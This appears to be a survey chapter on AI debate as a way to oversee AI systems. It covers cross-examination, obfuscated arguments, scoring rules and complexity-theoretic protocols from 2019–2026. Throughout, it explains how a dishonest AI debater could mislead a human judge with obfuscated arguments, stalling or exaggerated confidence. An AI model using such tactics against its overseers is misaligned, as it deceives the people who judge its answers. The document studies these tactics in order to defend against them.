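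Human debaters can't be copied the way software can, so the team asked them to go back and replay the debate whenever an answer surprised the other side. This only works if both sides play in good faith. The team also proposed, but had not tried, having debaters play in pairs. If a debater suspects that an opponent's answer has shifted, the opponent's partner, who has seen only the earlier part of the debate, answers the same question. The challenger's partner then sees both answers and wins the debate by correctly guessing which one came from the person who had seen less. However, a pair that is about to lose can always call a challenge and win half the time by guessing at random.

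Cross-examination also has a theoretical benefit. Suppose the dishonest debater lies about the result of a computation with about a million steps. The honest debater asks for the state of the computation halfway through. One half must contain a mistake, so the debaters continue with that half, and after 20 halvings they are arguing about a single step. But if each state is too long for the judge to read, the dishonest debater can describe it vaguely and fill in the details later. With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask an earlier copy of the dishonest debater for any one digit of the state, so the dishonest debater has to settle on all the digits in advance.

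In the original theory of debate, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Cross-examination extends this to NEXP, which includes problems whose shortest known proofs are extremely long. Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

### More loopholes and more rules

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, published in December 2020, list several other tricks and the rules they added to stop them.

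A dishonest debater could make claims that were all true but misleading together. The honest debater had to contest one claim, and none of them was false. The researchers therefore added a question to every round about which answer was better given everything in that round, which the honest debater could contest instead. Ought's second expert had needed something similar when four reasonable subclaims about a film failed to support the root claim.

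Some statements are not clearly true or false, such as "The king of France is bald" when France has no king. The debates therefore shifted to which of two answers is better, as in Ought's question game.

The dishonest debater could also stall. If the rules pick at random whose choice of branch to follow, it can return to the same question whenever it is picked. Under the new rules, a debater has to give up a small part of its score to continue. The debate ends if neither is willing to do so, and if both are, chance decides who picks the next part. Ought's two-month game might have ended sooner if someone had had to give up some score for every new question.

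The last of these rules deals with uncertainty. Suppose a claim is 98 per cent likely to be true, and the honest debater says so, while the dishonest debater says 99.99 per cent. If the debater who gave the higher probability to the actual outcome wins, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100, so training would reward exaggeration. Barnes and Christiano instead score each debater by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Relative to the honest debater, the dishonest one then gains about 0.02 points each time the claim is true and loses about 5.3 each time it is false. Over 100 such claims, it finishes almost nine points behind.

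### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

None of these rules solved a problem Barnes had run into in 2019, while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She had a plausible argument, based on the Bernoulli principle, that one pipe would squirt farther than the other. She was fairly sure the argument was wrong, because otherwise one could build a perpetual-motion machine. But when she tried to answer it as the honest debater, she could not find the faulty step.

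By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano thought that a dishonest debater could often create such a situation on purpose. They call the result an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong, and the following conditions hold:

- A small number of bad steps is enough to make the argument invalid.
- The argument is so long that checking steps at random is unlikely to find a bad one.
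- Neither debater knows where the bad steps are.
- The honest debater can't convince the judge that an expert would be able to find a mistake in an argument of this kind if there were one.

The last condition matters because experts' failure to find a mistake in a long argument is a good reason for a judge to accept it only if experts usually find the mistakes in such arguments. Otherwise, the judge learns very little from their failure.

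#### How one flaw can disappear among a thousand steps

Barnes and Christiano show how to build an obfuscated argument in formal logic. Suppose the dishonest debater wants to defend a false statement *F*. It picks a statement *A* that is about 50 per cent likely to be true as far as either debater knows, and claims:

1. *A* is true.
2. If *A* is true, then *F* is true.

*F* follows from these two claims, so one of them must be false. The second is false if *A* is true, and the first is false if *A* is false. (In formal logic, an "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false.) The honest debater doesn't know whether *A* is true, so it can't tell which claim to contest.

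If the honest debater asks for support, the dishonest debater can split either claim again. To defend a claim *S*, it picks another fifty-fifty statement *B* and argues:

1. If *B*, then *S*.
2. If "if *B*, then *S*" is true, then *S* is true.

These always imply *S*. If *S* is true, both are true. If *S* is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on *B*. So the entire argument only ever has one false step, and every split makes it harder to find.

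After ten rounds of this, the argument has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 steps, of which 1,023 are true. The honest debater is certain that *F* is false, so it is certain that one of the steps is false. But it has to admit that any particular step is 99.9 per cent likely to be true. If it picks a half of the argument at random in each round, it has to guess right ten times in a row to reach the false step, and the chance of that is one in 1,024.

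Spot checks don't help much either. A judge who examines 100 steps at random has just under a 10 per cent chance of finding the false one. If the judge starts out thinking the argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false step, then 100 checks that find nothing wrong should raise the judge's confidence that it is sound from 50 per cent to only about 53 per cent.

A sound argument can look the same to the judge as one with a hidden flaw. Suppose the honest debater presents 1,024 steps that are all true, and the dishonest debater says that one of them must be wrong but that it can't tell which. In both cases, one debater says that a given step is certainly true, and the other says that it is 99.9 per cent likely to be true.

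#### A number that nobody can factor

Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography, where experts can know that a number is not prime without knowing what divides it. If 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1, by Fermat's little theorem. The remainder is 64, so we know that 91 is not prime without having to find its factors, 7 and 13.

RSA-2048 is a number more than 600 digits long, whose factors nobody has published. In the example, the honest debater uses a test of this general kind to show that RSA-2048 has smaller factors, and gives a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says that it has none. It picks a number *X* and claims that there are no prime factors below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which. If it could reliably tell which for any *X*, it could find the smaller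 factor in about a thousand questions by halving the range each time.

The researchers don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because an honest debater could probably explain that everyone knows factoring is hard, so failing to find the factors is no evidence that none exist. A commenter asked why the judge couldn't check all of the honest debater's proof, which is much shorter than a search through every possible factor. The example shows the difficulty the honest debater faces, but not how easily a judge might mistake a bad argument for a good one.

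#### The physics arguments

The physics examples are more worrying because the misleading arguments resemble honest ones. To build one, a debater chooses a claim that sounds relevant, would probably be true if its answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues that its answer follows from this claim, then supports the claim in the same way with another claim. After many rounds, it has either reached a claim that happens to be true or collected enough false claims to support almost anything.

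As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been using. They had hoped that honest arguments would be shorter, but those were long too. One honest argument already had about 30 claims with less than half of the tree written out. The largest disagreement about any claim at the bottom was between roughly 100 per cent and 96 per cent confidence. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim about physics, which the researchers thought was probably too much to ask.

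Barnes and Christiano do not report how often judges fell for obfuscated arguments. When a commenter asked whether they had shown the arguments to other experts to look for the flaws, they said they had not done so systematically. The physics examples therefore show that people who knew the subject got stuck, but not how common the problem is.

### Which premise fails

The inductive argument for Ought's question game assumes that the honest expert can find and defend the right answer to every sub-question. Obfuscated arguments violate this assumption. The honest expert can only offer a probability for each of the 1,024 steps, and for one of them this probability is badly misleading.

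A full tree of judges avoids this difficulty in principle, because a judge examines every step whether or not the honest expert objects to it. But the judges would have to be extremely accurate. If each is right 99.9 per cent of the time, a sound argument with 1,024 steps is accepted under the weakest-link rule only 36 per cent of the time. Barnes and Christiano point out that if checking every step is feasible, debate is unnecessary, because the debaters can write out their complete arguments and a model trained to imitate a careful human can read them.

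Robust arguments are less of a problem. If a conclusion can be wrong only when at least 100 of the 1,024 steps are wrong, then 30 random checks of the argument for a wrong conclusion will find at least one bad step about 95 per cent of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted for arguments that are robust in this way, or short enough that random checks would find a single flaw, but they doubted that many important decisions are supported by such arguments. An expert can often be 90 per cent sure of something, with good reason, without being able to write an argument that would make a layperson equally sure.

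Readers suggested several solutions. One proposed that the honest debater start a new debate about whether the other side's argument is obfuscated. The researchers called this the obvious next step, but worried that the honest debater's reasons would be hard to defend. A physicist may feel that an approach will get messy because similar approaches have before, and this feeling may be reliable even if there is no argument for it that a judge could check. The researchers thought that supervising such knowledge would require other methods.

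Another suggestion was that both debaters write out their full arguments before the debate, then quote from each other's. The researchers agreed that this would work and was close to how they imagined running debates in practice. But it limits debate to arguments short enough to write down, and they had hoped debaters could explore small parts of an argument far too large for anyone to write. Protocols designed to limit the damage from obfuscation came later.

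### Do arguments ever end?

An obfuscated argument is long but finite. Abram Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* led to a dispute about arguments that might never end.

Demski wanted a case for debate that does not rely on breaking questions into parts. He assumes that every bad argument has an explanation of its flaw that a person would accept, which he calls a defeater. A defeater can also be a bad argument, in which case it has a defeater of its own. In his example, somebody has found $100 and asks what to do with it. One AI system suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the person may soon have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests doughnuts for the office. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten, and that people at the office are too health-conscious to eat many doughnuts.

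After each turn, the judge decides whether the new statement defeats the previous one. If it does, the speaker gains one point and the opponent loses two. Demski made the penalty larger than the gain so that a debater who has lost the argument would rather concede than lie. Suppose the debate has a 10 per cent chance of stopping after each turn, and the opponent will expose the lie if it gets another turn. With a one-point penalty, a liar would gain 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 points on average, so lying would be worthwhile. With the two-point penalty, the liar loses 0.8 points on average (1 − 1.8 = −0.8).

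Rohin Shah replied in the comments that the penalty also discourages honest objections. If the first debater lies, the second can gain one point by exposing the lie, but loses two if the first then rebuts the objection with another convincing lie. Exposing the lie is worthwhile only if the chance of such a rebuttal is below one half. Otherwise the second debater does better to concede, and the first debater wins by lying.

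Shah thought the deeper problem was that every argument, honest or dishonest, might have a convincing reply. Then no scoring rule based on the judge's opinion could distinguish honesty from lying. Either the debaters would give up after the first statement, or the result would depend on who got the last word. He thought one has to assume that at least some honest arguments have no convincing reply. Demski conceded that he had not given much of a reason for his scoring rule. But he preferred a weaker assumption, that everything may have a convincing reply but dishonest replies are harder to find. Whether training would then lead to honesty depends on how much harder they are to find, and neither had evidence about that.

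#### A proof that 2 + 2 = 5

Shah separately argued that honesty wins if the right answer has a finite tree that the judge can check step by step, as the weak version of the factored cognition hypothesis assumes. The honest debater presents the top of the tree, the opponent has to dispute one of its parts, and the honest debater then presents the support for that part. Each round brings them one level closer to the bottom, where the judge sides with the honest debater.

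Demski answered with a debate about 2 + 2. The honest debater shows in a few steps that the sum is 4. The dishonest debater disputes none of these steps, but argues that 2 + 2 is 5 because 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. If the honest debater contests 2 + 3 = 6, the dishonest one can defend it by arguing that 2 + 4 is 7, and so on forever. At every level, the conclusion follows from the claim below it, which is also false.

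The honest debater could ask how long the argument will be, but the dishonest one can name a very large number. So Shah's argument needs a rule that forces the dishonest debater to contest the honest debater's tree, and Demski pointed out that the rules of Barnes and colleagues have no such rule. The dishonest debater can steer the debate into its own endless tree by picking one of the honest debater's objections. Shah suggested following both trees in parallel, which only doubles the work. The honest tree would then reach the bottom while the other was still growing.

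A depth limit also stops the endless tree, but it excludes some honest arguments too. Shah accepted that some questions probably have no tree that fits within a fixed maximum depth. Some true answers have no tree of any size. If Plato ate fish for lunch two days before he met Socrates, no argument available today could show it. Shah said the honest answer to a question about that lunch is that we don't know.

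#### Harth's debate trees

Rafael Harth worked out which questions debate can settle in an idealised case, in a series of posts he finished in January 2021. In his version, one debater gives an answer and explains it with a list of statements. One statement is always that the others together imply the answer, so anyone who rejects the answer has to reject something on the list. The second debater points to a statement, and the first either explains it in the same way or ends the debate, which it must do after a finite number of rounds. The judge then tries to verify the last statement. If the judge is unsure, the second debater wins.

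Every statement *s* has a difficulty *d*(*s*), which measures how hard it is for this particular judge to verify. Harth sets the scale so that the judge can verify *s* if *d*(*s*) ≤ 1. Let *D*₀ be the set of these statements. Let *D*₁ contain *D*₀ and every statement that has an explanation consisting only of statements in *D*₀. *D*₂ is built from *D*₁ in the same way, and so on.

Harth proves that an honest first debater can always win if and only if the right answer belongs to one of these sets. If the answer is in *D*₃, for example, the first debater can explain it with statements in *D*₂. The opponent picks one of these, and the first debater explains it with statements in *D*₁. After one more round, the judge is left with a statement in *D*₀. If the answer is in none of the sets, every explanation of it contains at least one statement that is also in none of them. The opponent can pick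 such a statement each round, so the debate ends on one that is too hard for the judge.

This rule also deals with the proof that 2 + 2 = 5. The proof's defender has to stop at some step, perhaps 2 + 9 = 12, which the judge cannot verify because it is false. The rule works because the burden of proof is always on the first debater.

The proof covers only honest first debaters and leaves open whether a dishonest one could also win. It also assumes that both debaters are as powerful as possible. Harth notes that a weaker second debater may fail to pick the most doubtful statement, so more of the first debater's doubtful statements can go unchallenged. A debater facing an obfuscated argument has the same problem, because it can't find the flaw.

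### Can people break up every problem?

Harth was more hopeful about debate than about iterated amplification, where a person has to work out how to break the question down. If only one of 10,000 ways to explain an answer is easy to follow, a powerful debater will pick it, while a person who tries 100 at random has only a 1 per cent chance of finding it.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 against relying on such breakdowns at all. He accepts that people can divide up some problems very well, as they do on assembly lines and in competitive markets with many interchangeable products. But using this as the main approach to aligning AI requires breaking up every part of the problem, then every part of those parts, and a single part that people can't break up can be enough to ruin the result. If a project has 500 parts and people have an independent 99 per cent chance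 of breaking up each one, their chance of breaking up all of them is less than 1 per cent.

Wentworth asks whether a hundred people can achieve in a month what one person can when each of them has only a small and simple task. The impressive things large groups already do don't settle this, because a group can match one person by letting one member do all the work. The low success rate in Ought's relay experiment seems to support him, but some of the participants could not have solved the puzzles alone either.

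One reply is that organisations often fail because of internal competition and bad incentives, which need not exist in a tree of cooperating copies. Wentworth answered that in most of these proposals the workers imitate people, so he expected them to have the same problems as human groups.

Another reply is that the tree is for judging an answer, which requires a breakdown of the case for it. Experts who already know the answer can supply that breakdown, so a failed attempt to divide up the original work does not show that none exists. This helps factored evaluation more than factored generation, but only if a checkable case exists. The physicist's feeling that an approach will get messy may be one of the parts that are hard to break down.

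Shah had replied to Harth by defending the larger ambition on the basis of scale. If everyone in a tree has two assistants, the tree reaches about 10³⁰ workers at 99 levels below the root. Iterated amplification adds roughly one level per round of training, so with perfect imitation it would take about 99 rounds to approximate such a tree. A group of that size could try huge numbers of ways to break down a problem, and its reasoning would not have to resemble one person's. Shah therefore did not expect a small group of human participants to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook, and would not count their failure as strong evidence against the method.

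If he is right, experiments like Ought's could never have refuted factored cognition, which also makes the idea harder to test. Nor is the result of a larger tree any easier to check. In the discussion of their post, Barnes and Christiano warned that amplification has its own form of obfuscated argument, in which a question is broken down into subquestions that include some the model can't answer. Sometimes the only way to tell such a tree from a good one is to unpack all of it, which nobody can do with 10³⁰ workers in the tree.

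## 2023 to 2026: proofs of when the honest side can win

A dishonest debater can win with an obfuscated argument even though both sides know its answer is wrong. From 2023, several groups of researchers looked for rules that prevent this and tried to prove that the rules work. They started from the theory of debate that Irving and colleagues published in 2018, in which an algorithm replaces the human judge.

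### Debaters without limits

Complexity theorists sort problems by what a computer needs to solve them. A problem is in P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, as with Sudoku. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of moves, because a program can try every possible game in turn while remembering only the current one.

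Irving and colleagues matched these classes to kinds of supervision. A judge who works alone can settle problems in P, and one who checks a solution proposed by a single expert can settle problems in NP. With two debaters, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, in the sense that for each such problem there is a polynomial-time judge *H* who reaches the right answer if both debaters play perfectly in a debate with polynomially many statements.

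The proof is short because a textbook theorem does most of the work. The answer to any question *q* in PSPACE is yes exactly when a formula of this form holds:

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1

We can read the formula as a claim about a debate, namely that Alice has an opening statement *x*₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (*x*₁), she has a further statement *x*₂, and so on, until *H* rules in her favour. Alice can therefore win against any opponent if the answer is yes, and Bob can if it is no.

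Suppose the question is how many prime numbers have at most 300 binary digits. As with the primes up to 20, the debaters keep halving the range. Each time, Alice gives a count for each half, and Bob says which count is wrong. After 300 rounds, the judge only has to check the sums and test whether one number is prime.

Alice can lie by just writing down two plausible numbers, but Bob has to know which half count is wrong. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite would take him roughly 2¹⁵⁰ steps, or more than 10⁴⁴, too many for any computer. This difference doesn't affect the theorem, which assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and can therefore find the flaw in any obfuscated argument. Irving and colleagues called their results analogies and did not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

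### Writing out the whole argument

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed *doubly-efficient debate*, in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge needs far less time than either debater.

In the version with cross-examination, Alice writes out her entire argument, Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. If the argument has *T* steps, an honest debater does only slightly more work than going through them once. The number of human judgements stays the same however large *T* is. For a long legal contract, Alice would justify every passage, Bob would read everything, and the human judge would look at a single passage.

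Obfuscation doesn't work here because an obfuscated argument relies on claims that neither side can check, and these rules require Alice to keep going until a person could judge every step. However, somebody has to write all the steps. If every claim has *q* parts and the tree has depth *d*, there are *q*ᵈ steps at the bottom. Doubly-efficient debate therefore loses the main reduction in work that recursive debate was meant to provide.

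Bob must also recognise a bad step when he reads it. The proof assumes that both debaters can accurately predict human judgement on any question, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may overstate what the debaters can do.

They also considered judges who do not always give the same answer. In their example, a researcher asks for a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn that leaves out any study with clear methodological flaws. Alice excludes a study and says that 75 per cent of people would find such a flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75 per cent.

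Small errors in such probabilities can add up over many steps, so this version also requires Alice's plan to be *K*-Lipschitz, which means that if no human answer's probability changes by more than *δ*, the probability of the plan's final result changes by less than *K* × *δ*. The judge needs a number of samples proportional to *K*², so the method saves work only if *K* is much smaller than the square root of *T*.

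The number of samples is constant but not small. With *K* = 1 and the constants printed in the paper, raters would need to give about 20 million answers about the disputed step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues were interested in how the amount of work grows, and they say that their computer-checked version of the proof has different constants.

### Putting a probability on every part

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* returns to recursive debate, where nobody writes out the full argument. Bob now only has to say how likely each part is to be true, rather than where the flaw is.

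Alice, the prover, answers the root question, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the current claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. Alice picks the subclaim with which the debate continues.

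In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim. Until then, Alice earns points by catching Bob contradicting himself. If Bob gave a claim a 30 per cent probability, but his probabilities for its parts imply 80 per cent, Alice gains half that round's stake on average if she said "too low" and loses the same amount if she said "too high".

An argument might have 1,000 steps, split into ten parts at each of three levels, with exactly one false step and nobody knowing which. Bob is sure that the conclusion is false. He says that one of the ten subclaims at the top must be wrong, and gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice has to pick one and will probably pick a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by ten percentage points. If she splits that subclaim into ten, he gives each part 99 per cent and is off by one point. One level further down, he gives each step 99.9 per cent and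 is off by a tenth of a point. Alice gains almost nothing, because she doesn't know where the flaw is either. Bob's 99.9 per cent is therefore a good answer here, although the same admission lost him the argument in the debates of Barnes and Christiano.

A dishonest Bob can play the same way against a true conclusion. He gives the root claim a 0% chance of being true, says that exactly one of the ten subclaims must be false, and is again off by only ten points on each. One level further down, he is off by one point. By the time a human checks a claim, his error is too small to be penalized much.

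The paper therefore requires the honest argument to be *stable*. A step is *ρ*-stable if random errors in the correct answers to the subclaims, in any pattern that makes each answer wrong with probability at most *ε*, change the verdict on the claim above with probability at most *ρ* × *ε*. If ten subclaims all have to be true, *ρ* is 10, because ten errors that each have a 10 per cent chance can be arranged so that one of them always occurs. If a clear majority is enough, *ρ* is much smaller. The stakes grow by a factor of *ρ* every round, so if Alice is honest and finally exposes Bob, she wins back more than she has lost up to then.

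With a stable argument of depth *d*, an honest Alice who knows the answers earns at least 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever Bob does. If she is right on only a fraction of the questions, she earns at most that fraction of 1/*ρ*ᵈ⁺¹, plus a small amount that shrinks as Bob uses more computing power. This upper limit holds even if her arguments are unstable or obfuscated. Stability is therefore needed only for accepting true claims. If the only argument for a true answer is unstable, Alice loses, because the rules provide no way to distinguish it from an obfuscated one.

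The guarantee has several weaknesses. It holds on average over many questions, so Bob may still lose on a particular one. His winning strategy depends on Alice's, and the proof finds it by a procedure that requires the correct answers, so the procedure can't be run in practice. The proof therefore shows that a good strategy exists, but training would have to find it. The bound on Bob's effort also contains the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per claim. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion.

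The first version of the paper, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem because its definition of stability limited the wrong kind of probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the corrected version from July 2026 lists them as authors.

### How little the judge can read

A separate line of work measures only what the judge has to read, not the debaters' effort. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the *debate query complexity* of a problem as the smallest number of bits the judge must read, in the question and the debate together, to be sure of the right answer.

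Suppose a circuit computes the answer. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which combines two earlier bits into a new one, for example by outputting 1 only if both are 1. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. For a circuit with *s* gates, the judge reads log₂ *s* bits to learn which gate Bob means, then three more for the gate's output and its two inputs. The total is at most

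log₂ *s* + 3.

For a circuit with 2²⁰ gates (about a million), the judge needs to read 23 bits. This is less than three characters of ordinary text, while judges in Ought's question game could read 650 characters.

The same trick works on the judge's reasoning. If a debate has a polynomial-time judge, Alice can write out the judge's calculation and Bob can point to a mistake in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply this to the 2018 theorem and show that a judge can settle any problem in PSPACE by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. This is close to the minimum, since any problem whose answer can depend on each of the question's *n* bits requires reading at least log₂ *n* bits. Letting the judge choose at random what to read saves at most about three bits.

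In the circuit example, Bob only has to check a million simple gates, which a computer can do easily. But for PSPACE problems in general, the debaters again need unlimited computing power, and no one knows how the number of bits changes when they have less. The theorem shows that the judge's reading time need not be the obstacle, but it does not help with flaws that Bob cannot find.

### Choosing what to check by lot

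*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the stability condition, but Bob no longer estimates probabilities. He picks the next subclaim at random, in a way that gives him a known chance of picking a lie.

In their example, Alice is an AI system that has written a research paper, and she claims that one of its statistical assumptions is justified. Everyone agrees that it is justified if most of the relevant publications are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 relevant publications and Alice says that 66 qualify. If her claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is lying about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing anything about the publications, and have at least a 17/66 chance (about one in four) of finding a lie. If Alice had said that only 50 qualified, she might have needed only one lie to reach a majority, and Bob's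 chance could have been as low as one in 50.

#### The protocol

1. Alice answers the root question.
2. She splits the current claim into subclaims and says whether each is true or false. If the combining rule, applied to these answers, does not give the answer she is defending, she loses.
3. Bob calculates how easily a few hidden errors could flip the verdict. This is the fractional block sensitivity, *ρ*. If it exceeds a limit set in advance, Alice loses.
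4. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation. The debate continues with Alice's answer to it.
5. After *d* levels, the judge checks Alice's last answer directly. If it is right, Alice wins, and if not, Bob does.

The third step puts the burden on Alice to find an argument that doesn't hang on a single detail.

#### The linear program

A *sensitive block* is a set of subclaims whose answers, if we changed all of them, would change the verdict. In the example, any 17 of the 66 supposedly qualifying publications form one. We give every sensitive block *B* a weight *w_B* of zero or more, and make the total as large as possible without putting more than one unit on any subclaim:

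maximise Σ *w_B* over all sensitive blocks *B*, with Σ *w_B* ≤ 1 over the blocks that contain *i*, for every subclaim *i*.

The maximum is *ρ*. Dividing all the weights by *ρ* makes them add up to 1, so they can serve as a liar's probabilities for choosing a block in which to lie. The verdict is always wrong under this strategy, but each answer is wrong with probability at most 1/*ρ*. When *ρ* is large, a liar can reliably flip the verdict even though any given answer is probably correct. The stability condition uses the same number, since a step is *ρ*-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most *ρ*.

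Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual describes Bob's side. He gives each subclaim *i* an amount of attention *tᵢ* of zero or more, and tries to use as little as possible while giving every sensitive block at least one unit:

minimise Σ *tᵢ* over all subclaims *i*, with Σ *tᵢ* ≥ 1 over the subclaims in *B*, for every sensitive block *B*.

The minimum is also *ρ*, and Bob picks subclaim *i* with probability *tᵢ*/*ρ*. In the example, *tᵢ* is 1/17 for each of the 66 publications and 0 for the other 33, so *ρ* is 66/17, or about 3.9. Li and colleagues get 4 because they use fractions of the total instead of whole publications. The exact value approaches 4 as the number of publications grows, and the figures below use 4.

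For a majority vote, Bob can find the solution from the symmetry of the problem. An irregular rule with 99 inputs may have an enormous number of sensitive blocks, which could make the solution hard to calculate.

#### Why a lie gets caught

Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is false, and let *B* be the set of subclaims she has answered falsely. If we corrected all those answers, the combining rule would give the true verdict, which differs from hers. So *B* is a sensitive block, and the attention on it is at least 1. The total attention is at most *ρ*, so Bob picks a subclaim in *B* with probability at least 1/*ρ*.

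If he does, Alice has to defend a false answer one level further down, and the same reasoning applies there. Over *d* levels, the chance that she is still defending a false answer at the bottom, or has already lost, is at least

(1/*ρ*)ᵈ = *ρ*⁻ᵈ.

The judge then sees that her last answer is wrong. An honest Alice with a stable argument never gives a false answer, so she wins every time.

With *ρ* = 4 and a depth of 3, one run of the debate catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/64. This is too low to rely on, but the chance that a lie survives *k* runs is at most (63/64)ᵏ, which falls below 1 per cent at *k* = 293. Each run needs one human judgement, so this takes 293 judgements instead of one for each of the 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom of the full tree.

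The saving depends almost entirely on the combining rule and on how clear the result is. The table assumes 99 subclaims per claim, a depth of 3 and the same situation at every level:

| Combining rule | Alice's answers | *ρ* | Chance of catching a lie in one run | Runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | All 99 true | 1.98 | 1 in 8 | 34 |
| Majority | 66 true | 4 | 1 in 64 | 293 |
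| Majority | 50 true | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | About 576,000 |
| Weakest link | All 99 true | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | About 4.5 million |
| Weakest link | 98 true, 1 false | 1 | Certain | 1 |

Under the weakest-link rule, which Ought used for its claim trees, a single lie can be anywhere, so Bob does best to pick among all 99 subclaims with equal probability. Random runs then take more work than reading every claim at the bottom once, because they hit some claims repeatedly. The last row shows the opposite case, in which Alice says that an argument fails because of one bad step, and Bob only has to look at that step.

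The obfuscated arguments of 2020 also fit this pattern. They split every claim into two parts that must both be true, so *ρ* is 2. At depth 10, the new protocol finds the flaw no more often than random guessing did, but it lets Bob reject such an argument as too sensitive if the limit on *ρ* is below 2.

Different levels can have different rules, and their sensitivities multiply. The claim that a publication is correct and supports the assumption consists of two claims that must both hold, so that level has a *ρ* of 2. A tree with a majority vote, then such a pair, then another majority vote has a chance of at least 1 in 32 (4 × 2 × 4). A few levels can require every claim to hold without making this chance too small, as long as each of those levels has few claims.

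The guarantee is also stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate. It holds for each question separately instead of on average. Honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, so Bob doesn't have to adapt to a particular Alice. His effort also no longer contains the factor 2³*ᵠ*, so an example with 99 subclaims is at least conceivable.

### Why no other rules can do much better

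Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind could work with far fewer judgements. They consider a checker who sees the whole tree, has help from an honest Bob, may question Alice freely and can ask for human judgement on *m* claims at the bottom. The claims are all different, and every level has a sensitivity of at least *ρ*.

Any such checker will look at some claims more often than others. The sensitivity of the whole tree is at least *ρ*ᵈ, and it follows that there is always some sensitive block of bottom claims that the checker looks at with probability at most *m*/*ρ*ᵈ. Now imagine two worlds that differ only in the human answers to the claims in that block. The root answer is different in the two worlds, but Alice can say the same things in both. Unless the checker happens to look inside the block, it cannot tell which world it is in. To be right with probability 1 −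 *ε* in both, it needs

*m* ≥ (1 − 2*ε*) × *ρ*ᵈ

judgements. For 99 per cent confidence in the majority example, this comes to 63, compared with the 293 that the protocol uses. Under the weakest-link rule, it comes to about 951,000 of the 970,299 claims.

The proof treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that one can see its answers to questions but not how it reaches them. Some famous results about checking computations avoid such limits by using the computation's code. Li and colleagues think this is implausible for human judgement, but they leave open whether some weaker assumption about it might help.

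The same condition appears when there is only one expert. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) argue in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate's requirement of two equally able systems, at least one of them truthful, may be unrealistic. They instead study a judge who questions a single untrusted expert. This works for a computation that relies on human answers if the result stays the same whenever at most a small fraction *ε* of the answers change. The judge can then check a random sample of the answers, and in one of their protocols the sample size is proportional to 1/*ε*. The method cannot work for every such computation, because the result may depend on every answer being right, and the judge would then have to check them all.

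Li and colleagues point out that this requirement is a special case of low sensitivity, with equal attention to every answer. In the example, a judge who picked at random from all 99 publications would have at least a 17/99 chance of finding a lie, or about one in six. Bob's chance is about one in four because he ignores the 33 that Alice doesn't rely on. Chen and colleagues' method needs a complete description of the computation at the start, whereas Alice can make up her argument as she goes along. If one expert is enough for robust arguments and two are not enough for delicate ones, the argument's structure may matter more than the number of experts.

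### What the theorems take for granted

The honest side has to do much less in Li and colleagues' protocol than in Ought's question game, because Bob no longer has to find anything. But the protocol still depends on versions of the three premises behind that game.

The judge must make no mistakes at the bottom of the tree. If the judge is wrong about 1 per cent of base cases, an honest Alice gets through all 293 runs without an adverse verdict only about 5 per cent of the time. Counting how often she loses would allow for some mistakes, but it takes many more runs. With a judge who is wrong 5 per cent of the time, an honest Alice loses 5 per cent of the runs, while one defending a false claim loses at least 6.4 per cent. Telling these rates apart with 99 per cent confidence takes about 6,000 runs, assuming the judge's mistakes are random. Ought's judges tended to make the same mistakes. In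 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already listed judges who are consistently wrong about some questions as an open problem.

Both sides must also agree beforehand on a correct combining rule. This is a large assumption because Alice chooses the subclaims. If there are 1,000 relevant publications, she could list 99 that support her and leave out the rest. Her answers would all be true, so Bob would find no errors, and *ρ* would be below 2. The theorem avoids this by assuming that the combining rule rejects any list from which true answers would lead to a false verdict. Li and colleagues expect that people can easily verify this, but judges in Ought's claim-tree experiment sometimes failed to notice that the subclaims did not support the conclusion.

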